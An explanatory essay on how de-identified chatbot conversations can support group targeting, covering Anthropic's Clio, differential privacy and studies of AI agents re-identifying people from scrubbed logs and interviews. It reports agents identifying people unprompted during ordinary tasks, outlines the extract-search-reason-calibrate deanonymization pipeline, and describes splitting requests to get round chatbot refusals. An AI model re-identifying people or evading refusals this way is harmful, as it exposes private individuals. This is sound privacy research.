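# Targeting groups with anonymized chatbot conversations: what de-identification protects and what it leaves exposed

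## How chat logs become statements about groups

The company that runs a chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude (the provider) holds a written record of every conversation. ChatGPT alone had 800 million users a week in November 2025, according to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025). Providers analyse these records to see what people use the product for and to catch abuse. They publish some of the results, and since February 2026 OpenAI has also used conversations to choose advertisements. Before publishing records or handing them over, a provider normally de-identifies them, which means removing names, contact details and other direct identifiers. The de-identified records can still reveal a good deal about kinds of people, such as job seekers or people who cannot sleep.

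### Three products

"Anonymized chat data" can refer to three different products. A scrubbed log is a single conversation with its identifiers removed, still readable from start to finish. An aggregate output is a count, a share or a summary computed over many conversations. A trait-prediction model takes in an account's activity and returns a guess about the account's owner, and it contains no readable file of conversations.

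OpenAI took a random sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations from December 2022 to November 2024 for a copyright case that the New York Times and other publishers brought. It ran them through a procedure that removes personal identifiers and other sensitive strings such as passwords. Other individual records are public. Researchers collected WildChat, a set of about a million conversations, by offering free chatbot access, and Anthropic released the transcripts of 1,250 interviews with working professionals in December 2025 (Li, 2026).

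Anthropic's usage statistics are aggregates. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), a post about its analysis system of the same name, reports that web and mobile app development accounted for over 10% of a sample of a million Claude conversations.

OpenAI runs a model that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* lists signals including how long the account has existed, the times of day when its owner is active and the age the user stated. *Ads in ChatGPT*, a company help page, adds the general topics a person discusses. An adult whose updated prediction is under 18 may get the teenage version of the product until they verify their age, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*.

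### One conversation through each stage

Marta Reyes, an invented user, is a night-shift nurse in a town of 6,000 people. She asks a chatbot to help her write to her manager, Tom Hale, to request two weeks' leave. She tells the chatbot that she has barely slept since her husband moved out in March and that she has had thoughts of suicide.

De-identification removes her name, her email address, Tom Hale and the town. It leaves the night shifts, the separation in March and the suicidal thoughts, because none of them is a direct identifier. If the provider also replaces her account identifier with a code, such as U-4471, the record becomes pseudonymous data. Anyone with the whole file can link it to everything else U-4471 wrote, including last month's questions about her son's rare blood disorder.

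Anonymous data is a stricter category, which in European law covers only data from which nobody can identify a person by means they are reasonably likely to use. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) summarizes three tests proposed in draft guidelines by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators. The tests require that no combination of attributes is unique to one person, that nobody can match the data to information about the same person held elsewhere, and that nobody can draw any specific, meaningful conclusion about an individual from it. Marta's scrubbed record probably fails all three. A colleague who knows about the separation could re-identify her from it and would then learn about the suicidal thoughts.

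Aggregation drops the individual record. In a sample of 250,000 conversations, Marta's might be counted as one of 1,900 in which someone wanted help asking for time off work. If the provider adds that a third of the 1,900 mentioned trouble sleeping, it has made a group-level inference, which would hold even if the sample had not included Marta's conversation.

The provider could also label a few thousand conversations as distressed or not distressed and train a model on them. Marta's words would slightly influence the model's parameters. The provider could then run the model on the conversations of someone who has never mentioned distress and deduce from his late hours and clipped messages that he is probably distressed. Deducing an unstated trait is called attribute inference, and it applies a pattern learned from a group to a particular account.

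### Clio, from conversation to cluster

Anthropic built Clio (short for "Claude insights and observations") to learn from a large amount of usage data that it had good reasons not to read directly. According to *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), users share sensitive material, human reviewers would find the work repetitive and sometimes distressing, and no team could read millions of messages a day. Competitive pressure also discouraged providers from publishing anything. Anthropic wanted to discover uses and abuses that nobody had predicted, which ordinary safety tests miss because they find only the problems that somebody thought to look for. The company compared Clio to Google Trends, which shows what people search for without showing who they are. It now calls the system Anthropic Insights.

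The 2024 version worked as follows.

1. Clio takes a random sample of conversations. An analyst can narrow the sample with a yes-or-no question that Claude answers for each one; before the 2024 US election, Anthropic selected conversations related to American politics or voting.
2. Claude answers a fixed set of questions about each conversation, for instance what the user's overall request was. Its instructions allow two sentences at most and forbid names, places and other proper nouns. Marta's conversation might come out as a request for help with a leave application because of exhaustion and suicidal thoughts. Ordinary code handles simple matters such as the number of turns.
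3. Another model converts each answer into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers, such that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. The k-means algorithm then divides the answers into k clusters. It starts from k provisional centres, assigns every answer to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members and repeats until the clusters settle. The number k can run to many thousands. Anthropic withholds the exact values, because an abuser could use them to work out how much coordinated activity would escape notice.
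4. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. The second condition matters because one person who returns to a subject 500 times would otherwise make a cluster alone.
5. Claude receives 50 answers from inside a cluster and 50 similar ones from outside it, and writes a two-sentence description and a title of at most ten words. This text is the cluster summary. Clio then arranges the clusters in a hierarchy from broad to narrow.
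6. A final model, the auditor, grades each summary for privacy from 1 to 5, and Clio removes those that could point to a person or a small group.

*CLIOPATRA* (2026), which describes an attack on the system, reduces it to four models in a row: extractor, embedder, summarizer and auditor.

The auditor grades how easily a summary identifies someone, not how sensitive its subject is. Its instructions include an example summary about a user's severe suicidal thoughts and self-harm, graded 5, "fully privacy-preserving". A large enough cluster of people in Marta's position would pass the audit.

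Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's accuracy on conversations they had generated, so they knew the right answers. Clio identified the correct topic out of 20 for 94% of 19,476 conversations in 15 languages, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set, about harmful subjects, its accuracy was 84%. A manual check of real clusters found that about 3% of conversations did not clearly belong in their assigned cluster.

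Tamkin and colleagues graded a sample of 5,000 conversations for privacy at three stages. About 10% of the raw conversations contained information that could identify a person or a specific small group or organization. The share fell to about 1.5% after the first summarizing step and to zero in the finished cluster summaries. The grader was a Claude model that had scored 98% on a separate test of 1,237 examples, so the zero depends on that model's accuracy. The researchers offered no formal guarantee such as differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change a result, because they found it hard to apply to free text.

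Those figures date from 2024 and come from models that Anthropic has since replaced. In August 2026 the company reported that a privacy laboratory at Imperial College London had spent two weeks trying to re-identify users from a new set of clusters and had identified none. It also warned against extending the old accuracy figures to questions about users' emotional state, which nobody had validated. The 2024 team had validated questions about the topic of a conversation. Anthropic adds that cluster titles tend to describe the most worrying conversations in a cluster, partly because the prompts slightly favour names that state harm plainly. The evidence for a cluster about distressed users is therefore weaker than the evidence for one about debugging Python.

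All of this applies to research runs. Anthropic also uses a version of Clio for safety work, without the minimum cluster sizes or the auditor, and a small number of authorized staff can trace its results to individual accounts, according to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*. In the election runs, staff followed up on clusters about politics with further review and removed some accounts, mostly for general campaigning work such as producing campaign material.

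### Learn, sort, reach

Targeting means choosing whom to reach, or what to show them, by segment. A segment is a set of people who get the same treatment because they share an observed or predicted trait. The targeter must first learn a pattern, for example that people who write after midnight about a separation tend to click on offers of quick loans. They must then use the pattern to decide who belongs in the segment, and reach those people through an advertisement, an email, the chatbot's own answers or a home visit.

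Learning about a group requires only aggregate outputs, which are cheap to produce. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. Sorting people requires some information about each person, which a cluster summary does not contain. That information has to come from a live conversation, an account history or a list from another source. Reaching people requires a channel, but an account is often enough, without a name. Anthropic's election enforcement followed the same steps, with removal as the action taken.

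A provider can therefore do all three without ever re-identifying anyone. It has the conversations, the accounts and the screen.

An advertiser can use most of that ability through OpenAI. The company's guide for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, invites them to write "context hints", which describe the conversations where their product might be relevant. OpenAI does the matching and shows the ad, though a hint does not guarantee a place in any particular conversation. OpenAI's rules keep ads away from chats about health, mental health and politics. The advertiser gets back total views and clicks, and cannot see the people in the segment unless they click. A click can reveal a little, because advertisers may put tracking tags in their links that can show which ad brought the visitor.

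Advertisers can also group people in advance. OpenAI's *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign* explains how to upload a list of email addresses or phone numbers and show ads only to the people on it, if at least 25,000 match. OpenAI does not reveal which ones matched. According to its developer changelog, OpenAI has accepted smaller lists since August 2026, but only for excluding people.

A contractor's options depend on the data it receives. The New York Times's technical consultants work with scrubbed logs, so they could learn patterns and group the records, but they would have to re-identify people before they could reach them. Firms that supply tracking and analytics code to chatbot websites may be far better placed to reach people. In *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) audited 42 chatbot sites and found that 21 leaked conversation titles to third-party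 trackers and nine leaked users' prompts word for word. Many also sent users' email addresses. A firm that receives a conversation title and an email address has what it needs for every step, from learning patterns to reaching people, and that data was never de-identified.

Outside researchers have had the least access. In spring 2026, teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of about 250,000 Claude conversations. They wrote the questions, Anthropic ran them, and the researchers saw only categories and percentages, as Anthropic describes in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). The researchers could learn from these results but do nothing further with them. Anthropic has since published the results, so anyone else can learn from them too.

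A government can compel a company to hand over chat logs. In November 2025 a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give all 20 million scrubbed conversations to the publishers suing it. OpenAI (2025) objected that more than 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the case, but a federal district court upheld the order on January 5, 2026, according to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that it has complied. Those logs went to private litigants and carried no names. A state that obtained account-level records for its own use could sort people into groups directly and reach them through its existing police and tax offices.

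### The question

There are three positions on whether someone can use unnamed, pooled conversations to find and influence a group, such as people who are vulnerable, dissenting or open to persuasion. Anthropic's position in its 2026 threat model is that population-level findings violate no one's privacy unless the group is so narrow that membership exposes individuals. OpenAI told the court in the New York Times case that someone may still be able to trace de-identified conversations to the people who wrote them. The third position is that a group can be wronged even when nobody identifies a single member, a risk that Tamkin and colleagues acknowledged in their own system and called group privacy.

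## The view that population-level findings violate no one's privacy

The clearest defence of this position came from a debate over the US census. In April 2021 the Census Bureau released a demonstration of a new system that protects people's answers by adding random noise to published statistics. In a working paper, Kenny and colleagues tested whether the noise stopped anyone from guessing a person's race or ethnicity. They built three predictors that use surname and address, one based on the ordinary 2010 census data and two on versions with added noise, and ran them on about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina. All three did about equally well, and Kenny and colleagues concluded that the new system might not fully protect privacy.

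In June 2021, ten specialists in privacy and cryptography, including Bun, Desfontaines and Dwork, replied in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* that the same result was a success. Their first example was smoking. Medical studies have shown that it causes cancer, so anyone who learns that a 40-year-old Mr S smokes can conclude that his risk is higher than average. Researchers established the link before Mr S was born, so they cannot have taken it from his records. The ten wrote that to call the conclusion a breach of his privacy "is to define science to be a privacy attack".

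They argued that the surname predictor is of the same kind. It combines the ethnic makeup of each census block with how common a surname is in each ethnic group. Surname and address take the place of smoking, and ethnicity takes the place of cancer. If a woman moves across the country or changes her name, the prediction about her may change even though her ethnicity and census form have not. The predictor therefore captures a relationship between names, places and ethnicity in the population, and contains nothing specific to her.

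The ten did accept that statistics can violate privacy. They noted that the bureau's protections for the 2010 census had failed so badly that publishing the tables was roughly equivalent to releasing nearly three quarters of the responses. Recovering what Marta Reyes told a chatbot about suicide would be such a violation, but learning that people who write at night about a separation often sleep badly would not.

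The comparison with chatbots is weaker on how a targeter gets information about an individual. In the argument about Mr S, somebody already knows that he smokes, and the North Carolina voter file already contained the names and addresses. Marta's messages are not on any public list, so anyone who wants to apply a pattern to her has to obtain them or a substitute for them. Bun and colleagues defended learning the pattern and drawing the inference, which is a separate matter from how a targeter obtained the input.

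### With and without one person

An older definition of privacy, from the statistician Dalenius, would have supported Kenny and colleagues' position. It counts a release as private only if nobody can use it to determine a sensitive fact about someone more accurately than they could have without it. Bassily, Groce and colleagues, in *Coupled-Worlds Privacy* (2013), pointed out that this would forbid publishing the link between smoking and cancer, since we can infer something from it about every known smoker. They found it odd to say that someone's privacy is violated if the supposed violation happens whether or not that person takes part in the study. They preferred to compare what an attacker learns from the full data with what the attacker would learn if one person's record were missing.

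Differential privacy turns this comparison into a formula. Let D and D′ be two data sets that differ in one person's record. Let M be the procedure that produces the published result, with some randomness in it, and let S be any set of possible results. M is differentially private if, for every such D, D′ and S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

One person's record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. The number ε is the privacy budget. At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.1, at ε = 1 it is 2.7, and at ε = 10 it is about 22,000. Near, Darais and colleagues, in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2023), give the traditional rule of thumb as ε of 1 or less. Many procedures need no δ, but where it is used, analysts keep it tiny because it covers rare failures, which might include publishing the whole data set.

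The limit holds whatever else an attacker knows, even every other record in the data. But it loosens as more results are released. Two releases with ε = 1 each can together expose a person to a privacy loss of up to ε = 2, which is why people speak of a privacy budget. Dwork (2011) warns in *The Promise of Differential Privacy* that overly accurate answers to too many questions will eventually destroy privacy. In draft guidelines from December 2023, the US standards agency NIST describes the guarantee in everyday terms as a promise that any privacy harm from the analysis could have happened even if you had not contributed your data.

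### A count of 10,000 distressed users

Suppose a provider wants to publish how many of its users showed signs of distress last month, and the true count is 10,000. Adding or removing one person changes the count by at most 1. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, an update of the 2006 paper that introduced differential privacy, show how much noise such a count needs. The provider adds a random number drawn from the Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls away exponentially on both sides. With the privacy parameter ε set to 1, the published figure is off by 1 on average, and by more than 3 only about 5% of the time. The typical size of the noise is the same whether the data cover a thousand people or a billion.

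The provider might publish 10,001. As a count of distressed users, this is off by only a hundredth of a percent, but it reveals very little about Marta. If she had never used the chatbot, the true count would have been 9,999, and the noise could easily have turned that into 10,001. A colleague might think there is a 1% chance that Marta is in the count and somehow know about every other user. The published figure could raise his estimate to 2.7% at most. If he had started at 50%, it could raise his estimate to 73%, so ε = 1 limits what he can learn about her but doesn't prevent him from learning anything.

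The example counts users. If the provider counted conversations instead, and one person could contribute up to 500, it would need 500 times as much noise to hide that person.

A provider can estimate the size of a group without ever learning who belongs to it. Social scientists have used a technique called randomized response since the 1960s to ask about embarrassing or illegal behaviour. In a version with ε = 1, each user's device would report truthfully whether the user was distressed 73% of the time and report the opposite otherwise. No single report would prove that a user was distressed, but the provider knows the error rate and can correct the total for it. With 250,000 users, its estimate of the number in distress would typically miss by about 480. A company could use an estimate that close to decide whether distressed users are numerous enough to be worth an advertising campaign.

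### Why a large group stays visible

In differential privacy, "group privacy" is a guarantee for any k particular people whose records are in the data, such as a family of four, not for distressed users as a population. If we change these k people's records one at a time, each change multiplies the probability of a result by at most e^ε, so all k changes multiply it by at most e^(kε). The bound therefore grows from ε for one person to kε for k people.

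At ε = 1, the factor is 55 for a family of four and 22,000 for ten people. For 10,000 distressed users it has more than 4,300 digits, so the bound rules nothing out. The guarantee fails for smaller groups when a procedure relies on δ, because δ grows with group size too. *The Complexity of Differential Privacy* (Vadhan, 2017) gives its value for a group of k people as k·e^(kε)·δ. With ε = 1 and a δ of one in a billion, this exceeds 1 for groups of 18 or more people, so any procedure satisfies the inequality.

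A stricter setting would not help, because an analysis that hid every large group would have nothing to report. To give all 10,000 users together the protection that one person has at ε = 1, the provider would have to set ε to 0.0001. The noise would then average 10,000, as much as the count itself. Dwork and colleagues note more generally that if ε is much smaller than one divided by the number of people in the data, nobody can usefully estimate any statistic about them.

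The finding thus depends on the distressed users as a group and very little on any one of them. Marta cannot prevent it by withholding her record, though she and the other 9,999 could if they all withheld theirs. Differential privacy does not account for this because it compares data sets that differ in only one person. It also does not cover distressed people who have never used the chatbot, even though the provider may now know something about them too.

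Vadhan accepts that "learning about the population implies learning about individuals". He also observes that an analyst cannot use a differentially private procedure to pick out someone in the data and act on them, whether as a candidate for a drug trial, a potential terrorist or a promising customer, because the output reveals so little about any one person. This helps the position considerably when the worry is targeting. Someone who holds only the noisy count of distressed users cannot turn it into a mailing list. They would have to apply what they had learned about distressed users in general to people they could already observe.

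### Anthropic's threat model

Anthropic takes the same position about its own users, although its research tool comes with no mathematical guarantee. Bassily and colleagues offer some support for releasing figures without noise. They argue that publishing the exact average income of Facebook's users would violate differential privacy, yet nobody could work out one user's income from that average without knowing the incomes of millions of others. However, their proofs concern sums and similar statistics, and don't cover the descriptions written by a language model that Anthropic also publishes.

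The company set out its position in August 2026, when it published the results of its pilot with Stanford, Oxford and METR. An appendix contains a privacy threat model, which is a list of the attacks that a release should withstand. Anthropic counts four outcomes as harms:

- linking an identifiable person to their use of Claude, for instance to a conversation about their bankruptcy;
- learning a sensitive fact about an identifiable person, such as a serious illness;
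- learning something sensitive about the members of a small, recognizable group, such as one local congregation;
- linking an identifiable organization to something it has not made public.

Anthropic considered "population-level inference about anonymous users" and decided that it was not a privacy harm. Its example is the finding that some Claude users are looking for work. Anthropic says this is a fact about millions of people and that "no individual can be shown to be among them, however sensitive the topic". It adds that hiding such patterns would badly damage the research, because the purpose of the research is to find them.

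Anthropic sets no fixed size below which a group counts as small. The threshold depends on the subject. The company would worry much less about narrowing a cluster to twenty real people if the subject were swimming than if it were advice on ending a relationship. By this reasoning, a cluster of distressed users is acceptable unless it is narrowed to a group such as night-shift nurses in a town of 6,000.

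The imagined attacker is a competent outsider with the published data, anything a member of the public could find, the best available AI models and some money to spend on them. Auditors acting as this attacker found no violation. This attacker knows much less than the one assumed in differential privacy, who may know every record but one, and in some cases the difference matters. For example, if Anthropic reports that 70% of a cluster of 100 conversations showed low frustration and 29% medium, anyone can deduce that the remaining conversation showed high frustration. A differentially private release would have obscured this, but Anthropic does not regard it as a harm unless it leads to one of the four outcomes above.

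The threat model also excludes Anthropic's internal use of the tool and its general handling of user data, so it does not cover what a provider could do with its own findings, conversations and screen.

Concerns about groups appear in one parenthetical sentence, as a matter for study design and approval. In the pilot, Anthropic's staff helped the researchers word their questions and checked the proposals for legal risk. Its legal and privacy teams then applied the standards they use for the company's own research. Staff also read every cluster before sharing it, and redacted or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters in each study. They asked whether sharing the data would compromise "user privacy or safety", which could in principle include the safety of a group. Anthropic describes no separate test of whether someone could use a finding against the group it describes.

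### What the findings are good for

The strongest practical argument for publishing is that the companies will have this knowledge anyway. Anthropic (2026) says that data on how people use AI is concentrated in a few laboratories. Outsiders can read the analyses those companies choose to publish or study public collections of conversations, which lean towards casual use. In the pilot, Anthropic could object to a write-up only over users' privacy, its own confidential information, accuracy, or information that would help people break its rules, so it had no right to suppress a conclusion just because it was unwelcome.

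The Stanford team found that in more than half of the conversations, users gave Claude a task that affected other people or would be hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly did such tasks themselves. Users were most likely to bring these tasks to Claude when they wanted professional guidance, particularly on law or money. Both a regulator and a company that sells loans would want to know this.

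Oxford's study comes closest to research on wellbeing, which Anthropic's research team lists as one of its subjects on its *Societal Impacts* page. Early results show that users tended to be more positive in conversations where Claude was warm, and to push back where it refused or disagreed. These are correlations, and cheerful users may just as easily have prompted Claude's warmth. The results also depend on Claude's judgments of how people felt, which the 2024 accuracy tests did not cover. Anthropic removed the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that a badly worded prompt had produced misleading descriptions.

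That episode points to a drawback of the privacy protections. Anthropic acknowledges that errors of this kind are hard to catch because nobody is allowed to read the underlying conversations. The researchers could test their questions on WildChat, whose conversations they could read, but some questions that worked there failed on real Claude traffic. Anthropic also chose partners it already knew and trusted, and it paid for the runs. The pilot gave outsiders more independence than they had before, but they still had to trust the company's account of its own data.

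Aggregate analysis can also expose misuse. When the studies turned up clusters of people breaking Anthropic's rules, the company passed the aggregated results to its safeguards team. It also told the researchers about most of these clusters, withholding only descriptions of how users had got around its protections. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports a similar analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. About 5.75% of US conversations on its consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and about 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting. Requests that broke the company's election rules appeared in about 0.002%, or one in 50,000. That is a handful of conversations at most, so the result is better evidence that such requests were rare than of their exact rate.

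Population-level findings can also help the groups they describe by exposing discrimination against them. *It's Not Privacy, and It's Not Fair* (Dwork and Mulligan, 2013) describes a shop that offers a discount to customers who buy free weights and men's shirts. The rule never mentions sex, but it would routinely give the discount to men and not to women. Discovering this requires knowing how men's and women's purchases differ, so privacy rules that kept all such information out of reach would also hide the discrimination. Similarly, showing that a chatbot gives distressed users worse answers requires statistics about those users.

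### What the position concedes

This view allows that population-level findings can cause harm. In Dwork's smoking example, a smoker called Mary pays higher insurance premiums after researchers show that smoking causes cancer, though the finding also leads her to join a programme to stop smoking. Dwork acknowledges that the finding harms Mary, but her premiums would have risen whether or not her data were in the study, so taking part did not harm her. Differential privacy is meant to ensure that the only harms she faces come from a study's conclusions, and it cannot prevent an insurer from acting on those conclusions.

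Dwork went further two years later, writing with Mulligan that neither privacy controls nor greater transparency would settle people's worries about how companies classify and segment them. In their view, asking permission does not solve the problem because a company can obtain every record with consent and still use the results to disadvantage some people. They also noted that privacy-preserving advertising systems lend support to the view that tracking people and auctioning their attention is acceptable as long as nobody learns who they are.

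They still declined to call these privacy problems. They argued that when classification narrows what people see or reduces their autonomy, the objection is to how a company treats people, which controls on information would not address. Someone who thinks an advertisement for quick loans wronged Marta can therefore agree with Bun and colleagues about privacy and still want the advertisement stopped. Dwork and Mulligan suggested that people outside the company, such as policymakers, could define which customers a system must treat alike, and that testers could then feed it invented customers to see whether it did.

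## The view that de-identified conversations can still be traced to people

The defence of population-level findings applies to counts and averages over thousands of people, not to a scrubbed log, which records one person's conversation. OpenAI told a court in 2025 that someone might still trace such logs to the people who wrote them, and research published since largely supports the warning. Researchers have also begun to test whether a cluster summary, which contains no full conversation, can reveal a person's identity.

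Tracing matters for targeting because someone who holds only de-identified logs has to re-identify people before reaching them. If an AI model can identify the people in even a few percent of the conversations for a dollar or two each, whoever holds the logs can build a contact list from them.

### Postcodes, searches and film ratings

Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, begin their account of re-identification with computer scientist Latanya Sweeney's 2000 estimate that postcode, birth date and sex together uniquely identify about 87% of people in the United States. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Suppose a postcode has 10,000 residents. Eighty years of birth dates and two sexes give about 58,400 combinations, so if each resident were equally likely to have any of them, about 84% would have one that nobody else there shares.

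In August 2006, AOL published the search histories of about 650,000 users, replacing each username with a number. New York Times reporters traced one number to a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, who confirmed that the searches were hers. Because all her searches carried the same number, the reporters could combine those about her town with those for people who shared her surname. Marta's code, U-4471, would link her conversations in the same way.

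Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov then showed that film ratings could identify people too. They matched ratings that Netflix had published without names to public profiles on IMDb, a film website. Their method gave more weight to films that few people had rated and allowed for small errors in scores and dates. They accepted a match only when the best candidate scored well above the second best.

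Many privacy laws stopped protecting a record once its holder had removed the identifiers. In *Broken Promises of Privacy* (2009), the law professor Paul Ohm argued that computer scientists had disproved the assumption behind that rule, which was that removing identifiers keeps people from being traced. He also pointed out that a data set can be safe when it is released and become traceable later, as other information about the same people accumulates.

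For years, de-identified data was protected mainly by the effort needed to trace it, which took either tidy tables and a purpose-built algorithm or reporters with enough time. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) repeated both attacks with AI agents that had only general instructions. In the Netflix test, an agent received the ratings of 1,000 users and a fragment of one user's history, with deliberate errors in the scores and dates. When the fragment contained two films, an agent running GPT-5 found the right user 79.2% of the time, compared with 56.0% to 60.2% for Narayanan and Shmatikov's method. Claude 4.5 did no better than the old method, at 53.3%. With eight films, all of them succeeded at least 97% of the time.

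For the AOL test, Ko and colleagues removed search histories in which people had searched for their own names. They then chose 40 with repeated searches about the same places, jobs or interests. An agent with web access identified the people behind ten of them, and the researchers confirmed each name against public records. This 25% rate does not estimate the rate for AOL users in general, because the researchers chose histories that seemed easier to identify.

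The same study found that agents sometimes identify people without anyone asking them to. Ko and colleagues made up pairs of small tables with one person in common, then asked the agents an ordinary business question that required both tables. Claude 4.5 pointed out the shared person in 70% to 80% of cases, and GPT-5 in 25% at most. Adding a privacy instruction cut these rates to 7% for Claude 4.5 and zero for GPT-5.

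### Matching accounts with language models

Chatbot conversations consist of ordinary writing rather than structured data such as ratings and postcodes. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could trace people from such writing. The study began with 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A model condensed each user's posts into a profile and removed names, handles and personal web addresses. An agent with web search then tried to identify the person.

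The agent named 226 of the 338 correctly (67%), named 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for almost all the others. Its precision, the share of the names it offered that were right, was therefore about 90%. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

This experiment could not separate the model's contribution from the search engine's, so Lermen and colleagues built a second, four-stage system that matches people across two fixed collections of text without using the web.

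1. Extract. A model reads everything a person has posted and writes a short profile covering such things as their job, city and interests, and details they have let slip.
2. Search. The system computes an embedding of each profile, much as Clio does for conversations, and retrieves the candidates whose embeddings are closest.
3. Reason. A cheap model reads the closest candidates, 100 of them in the main test, and picks the likeliest or none. A stronger model then checks that one pair in detail.
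4. Calibrate. The stronger model gives the match a confidence score, and the attacker discards every match below a chosen score. A higher cut-off yields fewer names and fewer mistakes.

Lermen and colleagues gave this system 987 LinkedIn profiles and had it look for each person's scrubbed Hacker News account among about 89,000. With a cut-off at which 99% of its matches were right, it found 45.1% of the people (its recall), while Narayanan and Shmatikov's method found 0.1%. The comparison is a little unfair to the older method, because Narayanan and Shmatikov designed it for tables of ratings and Lermen and colleagues had to adapt it to jobs, schools and programming languages. The new system's search stage alone found 4.4%, so most of the improvement came from its reasoning stage.

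A test closer to the Netflix attack gave much weaker results. The researchers took 9,781 Reddit users who discussed films in several communities and tried to match each user's posts in the largest community to their posts in the others. At 99% precision, the new system found 2.8% of them and the old method found none. At 90% precision, recall rose from 3.1% for people who had mentioned one film in both places to 48.1% for those who had mentioned ten or more.

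In another test, the researchers split each of 5,000 Reddit users' histories in two, with a one-year gap between the halves. The system matched about a third of the users at 99% precision. This is probably their closest test to an attack on a pseudonymous chat file, in which hundreds of messages share one code and the attacker has other writing by the same person.

Lermen and colleagues warn that their targets were easy to identify. Someone who links to LinkedIn from a public biography is not trying to hide, and removing the link afterwards does not make their posts more guarded. The models may also have seen Hacker News and Reddit posts during training. The researchers expect recall to be lower for people who want anonymity, but argue that the attack would not make more wrong guesses about them.

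Even if that is right, a larger share of the names could be wrong, because precision depends on what share of the targeted people can be found. Suppose an attack correctly names 40% of findable people and gives a wrong name for 1% of the rest. About 98% of the names will be right if half the people are findable, but only about 29% if one in a hundred is.

An attacker can respond by raising the cut-off. Lermen and colleagues calculate that their method could keep 90% precision even if only one person in 10,000 had a match, while still finding about 9% of those who did. But this requires the attack to name someone wrongly for no more than about one in a million people without a match. The researchers tested it on 5,000 such people, too few to measure so low a rate.

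### The Anthropic interviews

In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews that an AI system had conducted, with the participants' names removed. They can be used to test whether real de-identified conversations can be traced to people. The AI interviewer asked the 125 scientists among the participants to describe a recent research project from first idea to final output.

Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, picked out 24 interviews in which scientists seemed to be describing published work and had an AI agent search for it. The agent linked six of the interviews to specific publications. Some were theses, which have a single author, while others narrowed the interviewee down to a team of co-authors. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50. In several cases, the scientist gave the decisive details only because the AI interviewer asked follow-up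 questions.

Some participants had criticized colleagues or admitted doubts about their own technical skills. Others described uses of AI that their institutions or journals might not allow. A day after the release, Li wrote to Anthropic and suggested that it take the data down and ask participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the publication of their raw transcripts, and that it had advised them not to share identifying details if they wanted to stay anonymous. It described the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Yet its interviewer had told members of the general workforce group that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them.

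Lermen and colleagues ran their own agent on 33 of the scientists, and it returned 11 names. The researchers checked these by hand, judged nine correct and rejected two because the transcripts contradicted the public profiles of the people named. They had no list of true identities to check against, so they say neither their accuracy nor Li's can be fully verified. Ko and colleagues, working separately, counted six identifications. None of the teams has published the names, so nobody can tell how far the three sets overlap.

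The percentages also depend on which group is counted. The nine matches are 27% of the 33 scientists whom Lermen and colleagues tried to identify, but 7% of all 125 scientists. Wen and Li tried to identify the people in all 1,250 interviews, including office workers and artists. They repeated promising searches up to four times and kept a match only if the same person came up at least three times. That left 43 people, or 3.4%, and the rate was higher among scientists than in the other groups. This check removes guesses that change between searches, but it would not catch a mistake that the model makes every time.

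Wen and Li generated 822 artificial interviews from public information about real people who had taken questions on Reddit under their own names, so the correct matches were known. The five best of 15 set-ups identified 47% to 48% of the people. If the attacker kept only the matches a model marked as confident, the six strongest set-ups were right 89% to 97% of the time. Professors were the easiest to find and actors the hardest, probably because a professor's institution, subject and publications are all online and together point to one person. Wen and Li warn against applying these rates to everyone, since the people in the study had a public presence.

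Blocking web search would not prevent identification, because three models that anyone can download and run identified 15% to 28% of the interviewees using only their training data. Refusals by commercial chatbots offer limited protection, because an attacker can split the job into innocent-looking requests to summarize a text or find a publication, as Li did. Errors also cause harm, because when the right name appeared in the search results and the model picked someone else, that person usually had nothing to do with the interview.

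Wen and Li also tested the usual remedy of masking names and other standard identifiers. They ran Presidio, a widely used Microsoft masking tool, on 143 interviews in which at least one set-up had already identified the interviewee. The tool changed 0.42% of the characters. At least one of 12 set-ups could still identify the interviewee in 85.3% of cases, because the clues lay in ordinary phrases, such as a role mentioned alongside a project and a length of time.

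Heavier editing protects people much better than standard masking. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) started with 53 of the real interviews that an agent had traced to one person or a small set of people. After standard masking, attackers still traced between 26 and 40 of them, depending on the model. The researchers then had a language model find and rewrite passages with revealing combinations of details, which cut the number to between zero and seven. The rewritten interviews kept 72% to 76% of the information that the researchers had defined as useful for analysis. "De-identified" can therefore describe files with very different levels of risk, and the safer files are less useful for analysis.

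### Ordinary chat logs

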